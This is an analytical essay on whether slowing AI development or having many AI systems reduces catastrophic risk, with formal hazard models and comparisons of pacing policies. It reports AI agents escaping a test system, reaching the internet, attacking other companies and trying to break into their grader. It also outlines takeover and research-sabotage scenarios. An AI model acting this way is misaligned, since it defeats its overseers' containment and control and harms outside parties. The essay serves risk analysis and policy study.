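# Whether delay or plurality makes advanced AI systems safer

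## What delay, plurality and safety mean here

Two claims recur in debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. The first is that slower development is safer because it gives people longer to learn how to control powerful systems and prepare for their effects. The second is that many AI systems are safer than one because systems of similar power can expose, correct or resist any among them that goes wrong. Both claims are too vague to judge without specifying the kind of delay or plurality. Delay can mean anything from one company waiting a month to publish a model to a worldwide ban. Plurality could describe a thousand copies of one program or the rival AI projects of two nuclear powers.

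### Who makes the two claims

The claim that delay makes advanced AI safer gained its most prominent backers in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Among them were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worried that once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, capabilities might improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control the results. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside the statement, "Going slower would give us much-needed time to make it go well."

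The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast the most capable ("frontier") systems improve. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted governments involved because each company and each country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

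Earlier campaigns asked for more. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 71,000 people have signed.

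These policies differ in more than degree, and people who favour one often reject another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph argued for slowing down.

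The claim that plurality makes AI safer has no comparable petition, and it usually appears as a premise in an argument about something else. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in its *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei's hope is about AI systems stopping other AI systems, while Altman and Brockman's is about companies limiting one another. In a fuller version of the first hope, there are many AIs of roughly equal strength, and one that turns on people fares much as a criminal does in a working society. It does some damage, the others contain it, and its makers learn from the failure before they build the next one.

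### Kinds of delay

Delay is any measure that makes a given AI capability arrive, or reach the public, later than it otherwise would. Progress under a delay can still be faster than it is today. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than at present. For example, if automation would let a year of progress at today's rate happen in one month, a rule that made it take three months would be a delay, even though progress would still be four times as fast as today.

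The same authors, who work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, complain that "pacing" is vague, and the word does leave open what slows down. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it more tightly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Even so, people use "slowing AI" to mean at least four different things.

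In the mildest form of delay, progress continues under a limit. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, allows training to continue but requires companies to take adequate time to make each model safe, and lets outside evaluators confirm that they did. A small working example is the waiting period that Anthropic announced in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

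A pause is different, because capability stops advancing for a period. The 2023 letter set that period by the calendar. Altman and Brockman prefer to set it by capability, and say developers should not go past successive thresholds until they have demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as theirs, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh a verdict on the idea, but it does identify a gap, which is that a pause at a threshold has no fixed length. It lasts no time if the safeguards are ready when the threshold is reached, and is permanent if nobody can ever demonstrate them. Until someone specifies the threshold and the evidence that would lift the pause, it is hard to say how much delay the rule would cause.

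Developers can also finish a model and hold back its release. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Holding back a release gives defenders time to fix such flaws before attackers get the same tool. It does not by itself slow work on the next model, and in the meantime the developer has an ability that almost nobody else has.

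The last kind is the indefinite halt, such as the 2025 call for prohibition, which has conditions for ending but no date. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) also counts moving people and money from riskier lines of work to others as slowing dangerous AI. This option fits none of these kinds neatly. It makes the hazardous capability arrive later, although the total amount of research need not fall.

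A company can take any of these steps alone or as part of an agreement, and that can matter more than which step it takes. For example, if a leading company twelve months from some capability stops for a year while a rival fifteen months away keeps going, the world gets the capability only three months later. Amodei distinguishes what one company can commit to, what companies in democracies can coordinate, and what would need a global arrangement that includes authoritarian states. In the delays of autumn 2026, companies acted alone. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards to reach the internet, and that Anthropic put off pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model until at least January.

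### Levels of plurality

Plurality means that there are several AI systems, developers or powers, and none can dominate the rest. A world with a hundred modest systems and one overwhelming system is therefore not plural. Fist and colleagues describe how such a world could come about if a leading company automates its research and the models it uses internally pull further and further ahead of those available to everyone else.

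The parties that are supposed to check one another may be copies of one model, different models from one developer, models from rival developers, or the AI projects of rival states. There can be plurality at one of these levels but not at another. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task step by step, and a company might run a thousand agents on the same model. If training has left that model with a habit of treating rules as obstacles, every agent has the habit, including the agents assigned to supervise the others.

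Something close to this happened in July 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by a group of its agents, which escaped a sealed test system, got onto the internet and attacked other firms' computers. They got into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded them. Having many agents did not restrain any of them. But this was one incident at one developer, and it is poor evidence of how agents with different training would treat one another.

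Plurality can also exist at one level without existing at another. Two states might each have a single national AI project, which gives plurality between the states but not within them. Several companies might compete while all answering to one government. Rivals are also not always independent of each other. AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Anyone who claims that plurality is safer therefore has to specify the level they mean and what the parties at that level would restrain. For example, rival companies may well prevent any one of them from seizing power, yet all sell models with the same hidden fault.

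### Five routes to catastrophe

It also has to name the danger. A failure type is a distinct route to catastrophe, and five of them recur in these debates:

- Takeover is an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. For instance, a group of agents copies itself onto machines around the world, defends those machines, and leaves its developer with no way to shut it down.
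- Misuse is mass harm that people inflict with the help of AI, as when a small group uses a model to design a virus and to solve its laboratory problems, and then releases the virus.
- Conflict covers wars that AI causes or makes far worse. A government that expects a rival's AI to make the rival's army unbeatable within a year might bomb its data centres first.
- Concentration of power means that a few people gain control which nobody can take back from them. A president whose AI systems can do the work of the police, the army and the civil service no longer needs the cooperation of anyone who might refuse an order.
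- Gradual loss of human influence involves no seizure at all. Companies, courts and ministries hand over one decision after another because AI is cheaper and faster, until voters have no practical means of changing course.

The boundaries are not sharp. OpenAI's July incident was a loss of control, but people recovered control, so it was not a takeover. AI Futures Project admits it is hard to say exactly when an irreversible takeover has occurred, since an AI would probably gain power in many small steps. The group considers early markers, such as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Late markers are clear, but governments may have lost the power to intervene well before they appear. The group leans towards early markers, though it concedes that these are still somewhat vague.

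The evidence is also uneven across the types. For misuse, Fist and colleagues cite models that already design functional viral genomes and that outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory work. They call their account of power concentration speculative and support it with historical cases of companies that exploited an imbalance of power.

### Safer than what?

One course of action is safer than another if it leads to lower cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens during the period considered. Testing whether delay is safer therefore requires specifying the delay and the alternative. For example, a six-month pause by every developer may be safer than no pause, even if the same pause by only one developer is not.

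Cumulative risk builds up from hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Write h for the hazard per month and cut the period into very short steps of length dt. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − h·dt. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of these factors, and as the steps shrink the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period. The cumulative risk is what remains:

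P = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is about 11.3 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the earlier months. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent.

AI Futures Project suggests that rate, roughly 1 percent a month per company, as an example of a legal ceiling on existential risk, and calls it enormously high by the standards of aviation. Hazards from separate sources add, so three companies at the ceiling for eighteen months would give H = 3 × 18 × 0.01 = 0.54 and a cumulative risk of about 42 percent. In the same illustration, the group thinks the United States could lower the chance of takeover to a similar level, 40 percent, by regulating alone, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

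Under this formula, delay can either raise or lower cumulative risk. A hazard of 2 percent a month for one year and a hazard of 1 percent a month for two years both give H = 0.24, or a cumulative risk of about 21 percent, so a delay that halves the hazard but doubles the time spent under it leaves the risk unchanged. The effect of delay also depends largely on whether danger accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology (state risk) or comes from each advance to a new level (step risk). The period over which risk is counted has to be long enough to include whatever the delay postpones. If it ends in 2030, any measure that moves the dangerous systems to 2031 looks like a success.

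H can also be divided by failure type, provided that each catastrophe counts under only one type. A single measure can lower one part and raise another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a release lowers the misuse part of H from 0.04 to 0.02, because attackers lack the model, but raises the concentration-of-power part from 0.01 to 0.04, because only the developer has it. Total H then rises by 0.01, so holding back the release is less safe overall even though it reduces the risk of misuse.

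A safer course can still be worse overall, because delay postpones benefits as well as dangers. Fist and colleagues list faster economic growth and new cures among those benefits. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure. A somewhat later arrival hardly matters for distant generations, as Grace notes, but people alive now could die just before the treatments come. P does not include those losses, but it does reflect benefits that lower the risk of catastrophe. One objection that Grace collects is that advanced AI would help to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. If so, delay leaves those hazards in place for longer, and a count that includes every kind of catastrophe has to attribute the added risk to delay.

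## Risk that grows with time and risk that comes with each advance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk, because the longer people go without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that a large one will have hit the Earth. Running a new kind of machine for the first time is a step risk.

*State vs. step risk* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, explains that state risk is a reason to leave the risky state as soon as possible, whereas step risk creates no presumption for or against postponing the step. The entry also suggests that most existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is step risk, since humans create most of it. That inference seems hasty, because humans made nuclear weapons, yet the risk of nuclear war has built up every year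 since, much as the risk from asteroids does.

AI carries both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one AI developer under regulation and classifies the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world as state hazard. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. Slowing down therefore spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard without changing step hazard. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

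Nobody has measured how much of the danger from AI is state hazard, which grows with time, and how much is step hazard, which comes with each advance, but the division matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project's example puts the chance of takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed for eighteen months, which Gan converts to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the same development took three years and nobody learned anything useful in the extra time. The chance would still be 75 percent if all of the hazard were step hazard, but if all of it were state hazard, the cumulative hazard would double and the chance would be 94 percent.

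### What halving the speed does

In a mixed case, again with invented numbers, AI systems climb from one level of capability to a much higher one in twenty months. State hazard is 0.5 percent a month, which adds up to 20 × 0.005 = 0.10. The advances carry a total step hazard of 0.30, however long they take. The total hazard H is therefore 0.40, and the chance of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−0.40), or about 33 percent.

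At half speed the climb takes forty months. State hazard doubles to 0.20 while step hazard stays at 0.30, so H is 0.50 and P is 39 percent. If people use the added time well enough to halve the total hazard, H falls to 0.25 and P to 22 percent. Half speed is safer in this example only if the extra twenty months cut the total hazard by more than a fifth, which would bring H below its full-speed value of 0.40.

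Monthly hazard figures can be misleading when development pauses. At full speed, the hazard averages 2 percent a month. If developers stop for ten months halfway through, it drops to 0.5 percent, so people are safer in each month of the pause. But the same step hazard remains when development resumes, and the pause has added 0.05 to H. Unless someone learned how to reduce the remaining hazard during those ten months, P rises to 36 percent.

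### The argument for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this reasoning into a general case against slowing technology as a whole, including AI. They begin with the strong assumption that the hazard at any moment, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology the world has reached, A. Technology keeps rising without limit, so the world passes through every level exactly once.

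The total hazard is then the sum of δ(A) over time. Because each level comes up only once, the sum can also run over levels. If technology is moving at speed v when it reaches level A, the world takes dA/v of time to get from A to A + dA. It follows that

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/v dA

Speed appears only in the denominator of the integral on the right. If v doubles at every level, the world spends half as long at each one and H halves. Slower movement means more exposure at each level, including the most dangerous ones.

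Acceleration can still raise the hazard in the short run, because the world reaches dangerous levels of technology sooner. People at the time might well conclude that speed was making the world less safe, but under these assumptions they would be wrong about the total hazard, H. Stopping altogether is the worst choice, because the world then stays at a technology level with some positive hazard forever, and H grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

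The benefit of speed can be small even where the argument holds. In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When the danger lies in the steps

The result can change if the danger comes from developing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with speed v, in proportion to v^ζ. The world spends less time at each level when it moves faster, so exposure per level is proportional to v^ζ/v, or v^(ζ−1). Moving faster therefore raises exposure per level if ζ is greater than 1 and lowers it if ζ is less than 1.

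If ζ is 1, the formula no longer depends on speed, and all the risk is step risk. The paper compares this case to Russian roulette, following earlier work by the economist Charles Jones. A player who is going to pull the trigger five times faces the same danger whether it takes an hour or a year. Similarly, running the same experiments sooner or later does not change the risk. A permanent halt lowers pure step risk because the experiments are never run, but a temporary halt does not.

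If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If it is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, meaning that it rises more than proportionally, and speed itself adds danger. That could happen if, for example, developers who train new models twice as often have too little time to examine each one before starting the next. With ζ = 2, halving the speed in the worked example would cut the step hazard from 0.30 to 0.15. State hazard would still double to 0.20, so H would be 0.35, below the original 0.40. At a quarter of the speed, state hazard would be 0.40 and step hazard 0.075, so H would rise to 0.475, above the original. The safest pace is about 58 percent of the original one.

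The December 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), states the general result that the tension between state risk and transition risk can make the risk-minimizing growth rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. Summarizing that version in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

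A positive safest rate of progress rules out a permanent halt, but it could still be a tenth of today's pace. Whether it is above or below the current rate depends on the size of the state risk and on how sharply danger rises with speed, and nobody knows either for AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the case for speed is stronger if governments respond to danger by spending more on safety. Part of this result comes from an assumption they say the model overemphasizes, that one safety effort covers every experiment under way at the time. This assumption fits wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, which works equally well however many laboratories are active, but not safety equipment that each laboratory must have. AI seems closer to the second case, at least insofar as each new model needs its own tests.

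### Protection that improves with the calendar

The case for speed also fails if protection improves over time whether or not technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its danger that gets past society's protections. In this model, more advanced technology is always more dangerous. But x falls as (1+t)^−2 because safety policies and tools improve each year, and speeding up A does not make them improve faster.

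Suppose technology grows as (1+t)^k, so that a larger k means faster growth. The hazard is then (1+t)^(k−2), and for any k below 1 it adds up over all time to

H = 1/(1 − k)

The chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent when k = 1/2 (H = 2) and about 2 percent when k = 3/4 (H = 4). If k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Standing still (k = 0) gives the best odds, 37 percent, although it guaranteed disaster in the earlier model.

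Acceleration now raises the risk because it reduces preparation by more than it reduces the time spent in danger. On the slower path, with k = 1/2, technology reaches ten times its starting level when 1 + t is 100, and x has fallen to 1/10,000. On the faster path, with k = 3/4, it reaches that level when 1 + t is only about 22, and x is still about 1/464. The faster world passes through this level seven times as quickly, but the hazard there is more than twenty times as high, so its exposure at that level is about three times as great.

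Most arguments for slowing AI down rely on something like x. Legislatures and treaty negotiations, for instance, take much the same time however quickly models improve. Other protections depend on A. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, researchers can gain some safety knowledge only from more capable systems. Delay would then postpone part of the protection along with the danger. The counterexample doesn't establish how much a month of safety research achieves, but it does show that the conclusion in favour of speed depends on what drives x.

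### Whether risk ever falls

In both versions of the model, if the hazard does not eventually fall towards zero quickly enough for H to be finite, catastrophe is certain at any speed and acceleration can only change its date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, without more evidence, people who speed up technology to make the world safer are acting on a "blind hope".

They give an economic reason for this hope. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption to protect their lives. The hazard therefore rises at first and falls later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, which can be read as starting in 1949, the hazard rises for about a century before falling. This result requires each doubling of consumption to more than halve the value of a little more consumption. Otherwise,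 the chance of long-term survival in the model is zero.

Philosopher David Thorstad has doubted that the risk curve will turn downward. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model treats consumption as the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives this criticism, and in it technology does raise the hazard directly. But the model also assumes that governments choose the best policy given their own values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk falls far short of that standard, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. The competitive pressure that worries the signatories of *Pacing the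 Frontier* could produce such a failure.

The worked example tacitly makes the same assumption, because it stops counting risk when the AI systems reach the higher level. Suppose those systems carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, twice the old rate. Over a fixed period of forty months, the full-speed world spends twenty months reaching the higher level and twenty more at it, so H is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60 and P is 45 percent. The half-speed world has only just reached that level, with H at 0.50 and P at 39 percent. The slower world is now safer over those forty months, even if nobody learned anything on the way. Arriving early lowers the total risk only if the danger falls after arrival and the count runs long enough to include the decline.

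Standing still guarantees disaster under any constant hazard, given unlimited time, but that time can be very long. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe takes almost 700 years to reach one half, and a two-year pause adds 0.002 to H. The theorem is a good argument against stopping for ever, but it has little bearing on a pause of months or years.

### When to stop waiting

How long is it worth waiting before taking one dangerous step? Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021. Suppose that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, will either destroy humanity or end all other existential risks. Let m be the background hazard per year, and let p be the chance that the system turns out safe if people launch it now. The chance of surviving until time t and then launching safely is e^(−mt) × p(t). Waiting a moment longer lowers the first factor at the rate m and raises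 the second at the rate p′/p, where p′ is the yearly gain in p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

p′/p > m

Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best moment comes when "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard".

Given existing estimates of the background hazard, this rule favours a long wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds up the state risks from causes other than AI, using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. The risk per century is 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and about 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage, which totals roughly 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research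 on making AI pursue the intended goals would lower this by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the annual state risk. If state risk were all that mattered, he writes, the world could delay superintelligence for a thousand years with little added risk.

The one percentage point is a guess, and McAleese calls it very uncertain. But even if it is ten times too high, waiting would still be much safer. Anyone arguing for speed therefore has to identify a larger background hazard.

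McAleese suggests that risks from other new technologies could be a reason not to delay AI, since an aligned superintelligence might help manage them. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, mostly from future technologies, at about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.08 percent a year, still less than a tenth of the assumed yearly gain from research. This risk would begin to matter once research brought diminishing returns.

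*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, presents a more speculative argument, which it credits to Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have found no sign of a civilization that spread among them, so some step between a young star and such a civilization must be very hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, it is probably something other than runaway AI, which would itself spread visibly. In that case, people underestimate the other risks. But the hard step could just as well be the origin of life, billions of years ago, and then the lack of visible civilizations is not evidence about the background hazard.

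AI itself is the candidate most relevant to current policy. McAleese's 0.003 percent leaves out the systems already running, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test system in July 2026, before anyone had taken a step to superintelligence. If existing systems carried the 0.5 percent monthly risk used in the worked example, the risk would be 6 percent a year. McAleese's gain is one percentage point on a 50 percent chance of success, so p′/p is 2 percent. The rule would then favour going ahead, but only because Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all other danger. The model also assumes that people must live with the existing systems until then, although they could restrict them or switch them off.

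The table shows how much the background hazard matters if the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and shrinks continuously at 10 percent a year. At that rate, each year of delay reduces the launch risk by less than the year before.

| Background hazard per year | Where the figure comes from | Wait until launch risk is | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | McAleese's total for state risks other than AI | 0.03% | 74 years |
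| 0.1% | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for human-made risk today | 1% | 39 years |
| 2.5% | The ordinary death rate in Bostrom's model | 20% | 9 years |

The last row shows why Bostrom can recommend much shorter delays than other people who worry about extinction. His background hazard is the chance that a person alive today dies of any cause. He assumes that people have an average of forty years left to live and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years, so even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves the perspective that includes them for later work. However, ordinary deaths do not count towards cumulative risk, so they do not belong in m when it is used to calculate that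 risk, and the short delays do not follow.

### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

The analysis so far assumes that all technology speeds up or slows down together, but actual proposals to delay AI leave vaccines, batteries and most other research alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

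Bostrom calls this differential technological development. As McAleese quotes the definition, it means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. In the counterexample's terms, the aim is to lower x faster while A grows more slowly. A pause during which safety research continues is a policy of this kind, but one that also stops safety research only prolongs the time spent at the same level.

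The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If superintelligence came before advanced synthetic biology, the world might face only the risk from AI and then have AI's help with the other risks. McAleese calls developing AI first a reordering strategy, and says its main drawback is that rushing AI leaves less time to make it safe. He would rather slow all the risky technologies together, so that delaying AI does not leave the world facing the others without its help. But he admits that this may be hard to coordinate.

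It can also be hard to advance a safe technology without also advancing a related dangerous one. *Superintelligence 27* gives an example from Bostrom's book, brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Some people hoped that emulations would be safer than other AI because they would inherit human values. But research towards them might first produce AI that borrows from the brain's design without inheriting its values, which is probably worse than either emulations or AI not based on the brain. Vaccine development is easier to distinguish from pathogen engineering, although both use the same laboratory skills.

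Inside an AI company, safety work and capability work compete for the same chips. One rule that Gan studies would pause dedicated capability research and give its computing power to safety research. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to confirm that the capability research had stopped and that the computing power recorded as going to safety research was actually used for it.

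## Whether extra time produces extra safety

Giving computing power to safety research makes takeover less likely only if the research succeeds. Whether delay protects against takeover therefore depends on what people can learn in the added months. They need methods that give AI systems the intended goals, reveal what the systems are doing and keep them contained. Those methods also have to work on later, stronger systems, which may be able to evade a test that catches deception in today's models.

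### Four ways to slow the frontier

AI Futures Project has proposed four ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies, which would allow very different amounts of safety research. The simplest, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, but this would also leave none for safety experiments. Companies could also stockpile training data during the pause to use afterward.

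The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The proposal addresses this by making companies publish what they do with the safety share. A company that used that share to advance capabilities would be paying for research that its competitors could read. But companies might then keep their newest code out of the experiments, so the results would apply less well to their newest models.

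Under the third option, companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule slows research most when models are improving fastest. It also delays the point when an AI doing the research is capable of sabotaging it, for example by passing its own goals on to the next model.

The fourth is a risk ceiling. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to stay under a limit such as 1 percent a month. A company with good evidence of safety could go ahead, while one that caught its model misbehaving would have a strong reason to withdraw it. AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments can carry it out well, but worries that assessors may misjudge the risk or give in to pressure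 from companies. It also concedes that a limit on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to fund long-term research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so the policy may do less to turn time into safety knowledge.

The group's estimate that the chance of takeover would fall from 75 percent to around 40 applies to the risk ceiling alone. It covers the "takeoff", the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period would last eighteen months. AI Futures Project gives the figures "for the sake of example" and says the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment are highly uncertain. Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians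 of 5 to 10 percent.

### What a month of pause is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out what the AI Futures Project's figures imply. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. A company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, and the hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state hazard. The second is step hazard, which is the hazard per unit of capability gained, k(F), times the speed v at which capability rises. Gan measures S, the stock of safety knowledge, by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the basic model this knowledge never goes out of date, so work on a weak AI system protects people just as well from a much stronger one.

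If developers stop for a month, they gain some knowledge, m, which removes roughly that fraction of all the hazard still ahead, A. In the meantime people live with the state hazard of the existing model, w. The pause lowers total risk when

m·A > w

At the start of takeoff in Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. A one-month pause at that point cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.11 and the chance of takeover from 75 percent to about 72 percent. Starting shortly before month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is by then dangerous to have around and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

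Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on hazard and a limit on delay. The limit is twelve months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is a combined hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times that, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes just over 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months, which exceeds the twelve-month limit.

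The company has thirty months, eighteen for takeoff at full speed and twelve of permitted delay. That is more than the 17.2 months needed for safety research, but the company also has to develop the models in that time. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule would let the company finish it within the permitted delay.

One plan that can work is to devote all compute to safety research for a year, then follow the original development path twelve months late. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then match the original pace of capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8 percent chance of takeover, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only 69 percent as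 productive as Gan assumes. The drawback is that customers get nothing for thirty months. Safety research accounts for most of the improvement, because the chance of takeover would be 77 percent if the hazard stayed at its ceiling for all thirty months.

Gan describes the scenario's magnitudes as judgments rather than estimates, and the most important is the productivity of safety research. He takes the AI Futures Project's fall from 75 to 40 percent, treats it as the effect of a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, and solves for the rate of learning that would produce it. At that rate, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model can't be evidence that delay reduces risk, because Gan assumes that it does. The model does show how productive safety research would have to be for those figures to be right.

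McAleese's guess for the same quantity was far lower, at one percentage point a year. That rate cuts the cumulative hazard by about 3 percent in the first year, compared with 64 percent at Gan's rate. McAleese was writing about the research of 2022, and Amodei may well be right that current models make such research much more productive. But the estimated benefit of delay depends heavily on which rate is used. In Gan's formula, a one-year pause at the start of takeoff would lower the chance of takeover from 75 percent to 74.7 percent with McAleese's rate, and by 35 percentage points with Gan's.

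### Early or late

An early pause does better under Gan's formula, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer and the existing model is still fairly harmless. Waiting could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if methods developed on weak models stop working on strong ones. The table gives his results for a twelve-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety research instead.

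| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Share of early knowledge that still works by then | Best month to start | Chance of takeover if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half of the early knowledge makes the outcome about sixteen percentage points worse, whereas pausing at once instead of in the best month makes it at most three points worse. In this model, then, whether safety methods transfer to stronger systems matters much more than when the pause begins.

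AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AIs can help with alignment and governance. Fixed compute shares do poorly at this because most of the extra time they add comes while capabilities are still fairly low. This is one reason the group prefers a risk ceiling.

Gan's results suggest that the risk ceiling is also a bigger gamble. He compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. A pause that moves compute into safety research lowers the chance of takeover by 21 to 68 percentage points, and minimum compute shares lower it by 15 to 71. The effect of the risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of the rule about older models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. These last two rules can add much of their delay late, when it helps mainly if research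 becomes more productive as capability or compute grows, or if the danger continues after takeoff.

The two sides are closer than they look, because Gan's "early" pause begins only when AI can fully automate coding. AI Futures Project agrees that aggressive pacing should have started by about then, but the two sides disagree about whether to start it today. The median forecasts of AI Futures Project's members for full automation of coding fall between 2027 and 2030.

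### Pausing with the dangerous system in hand

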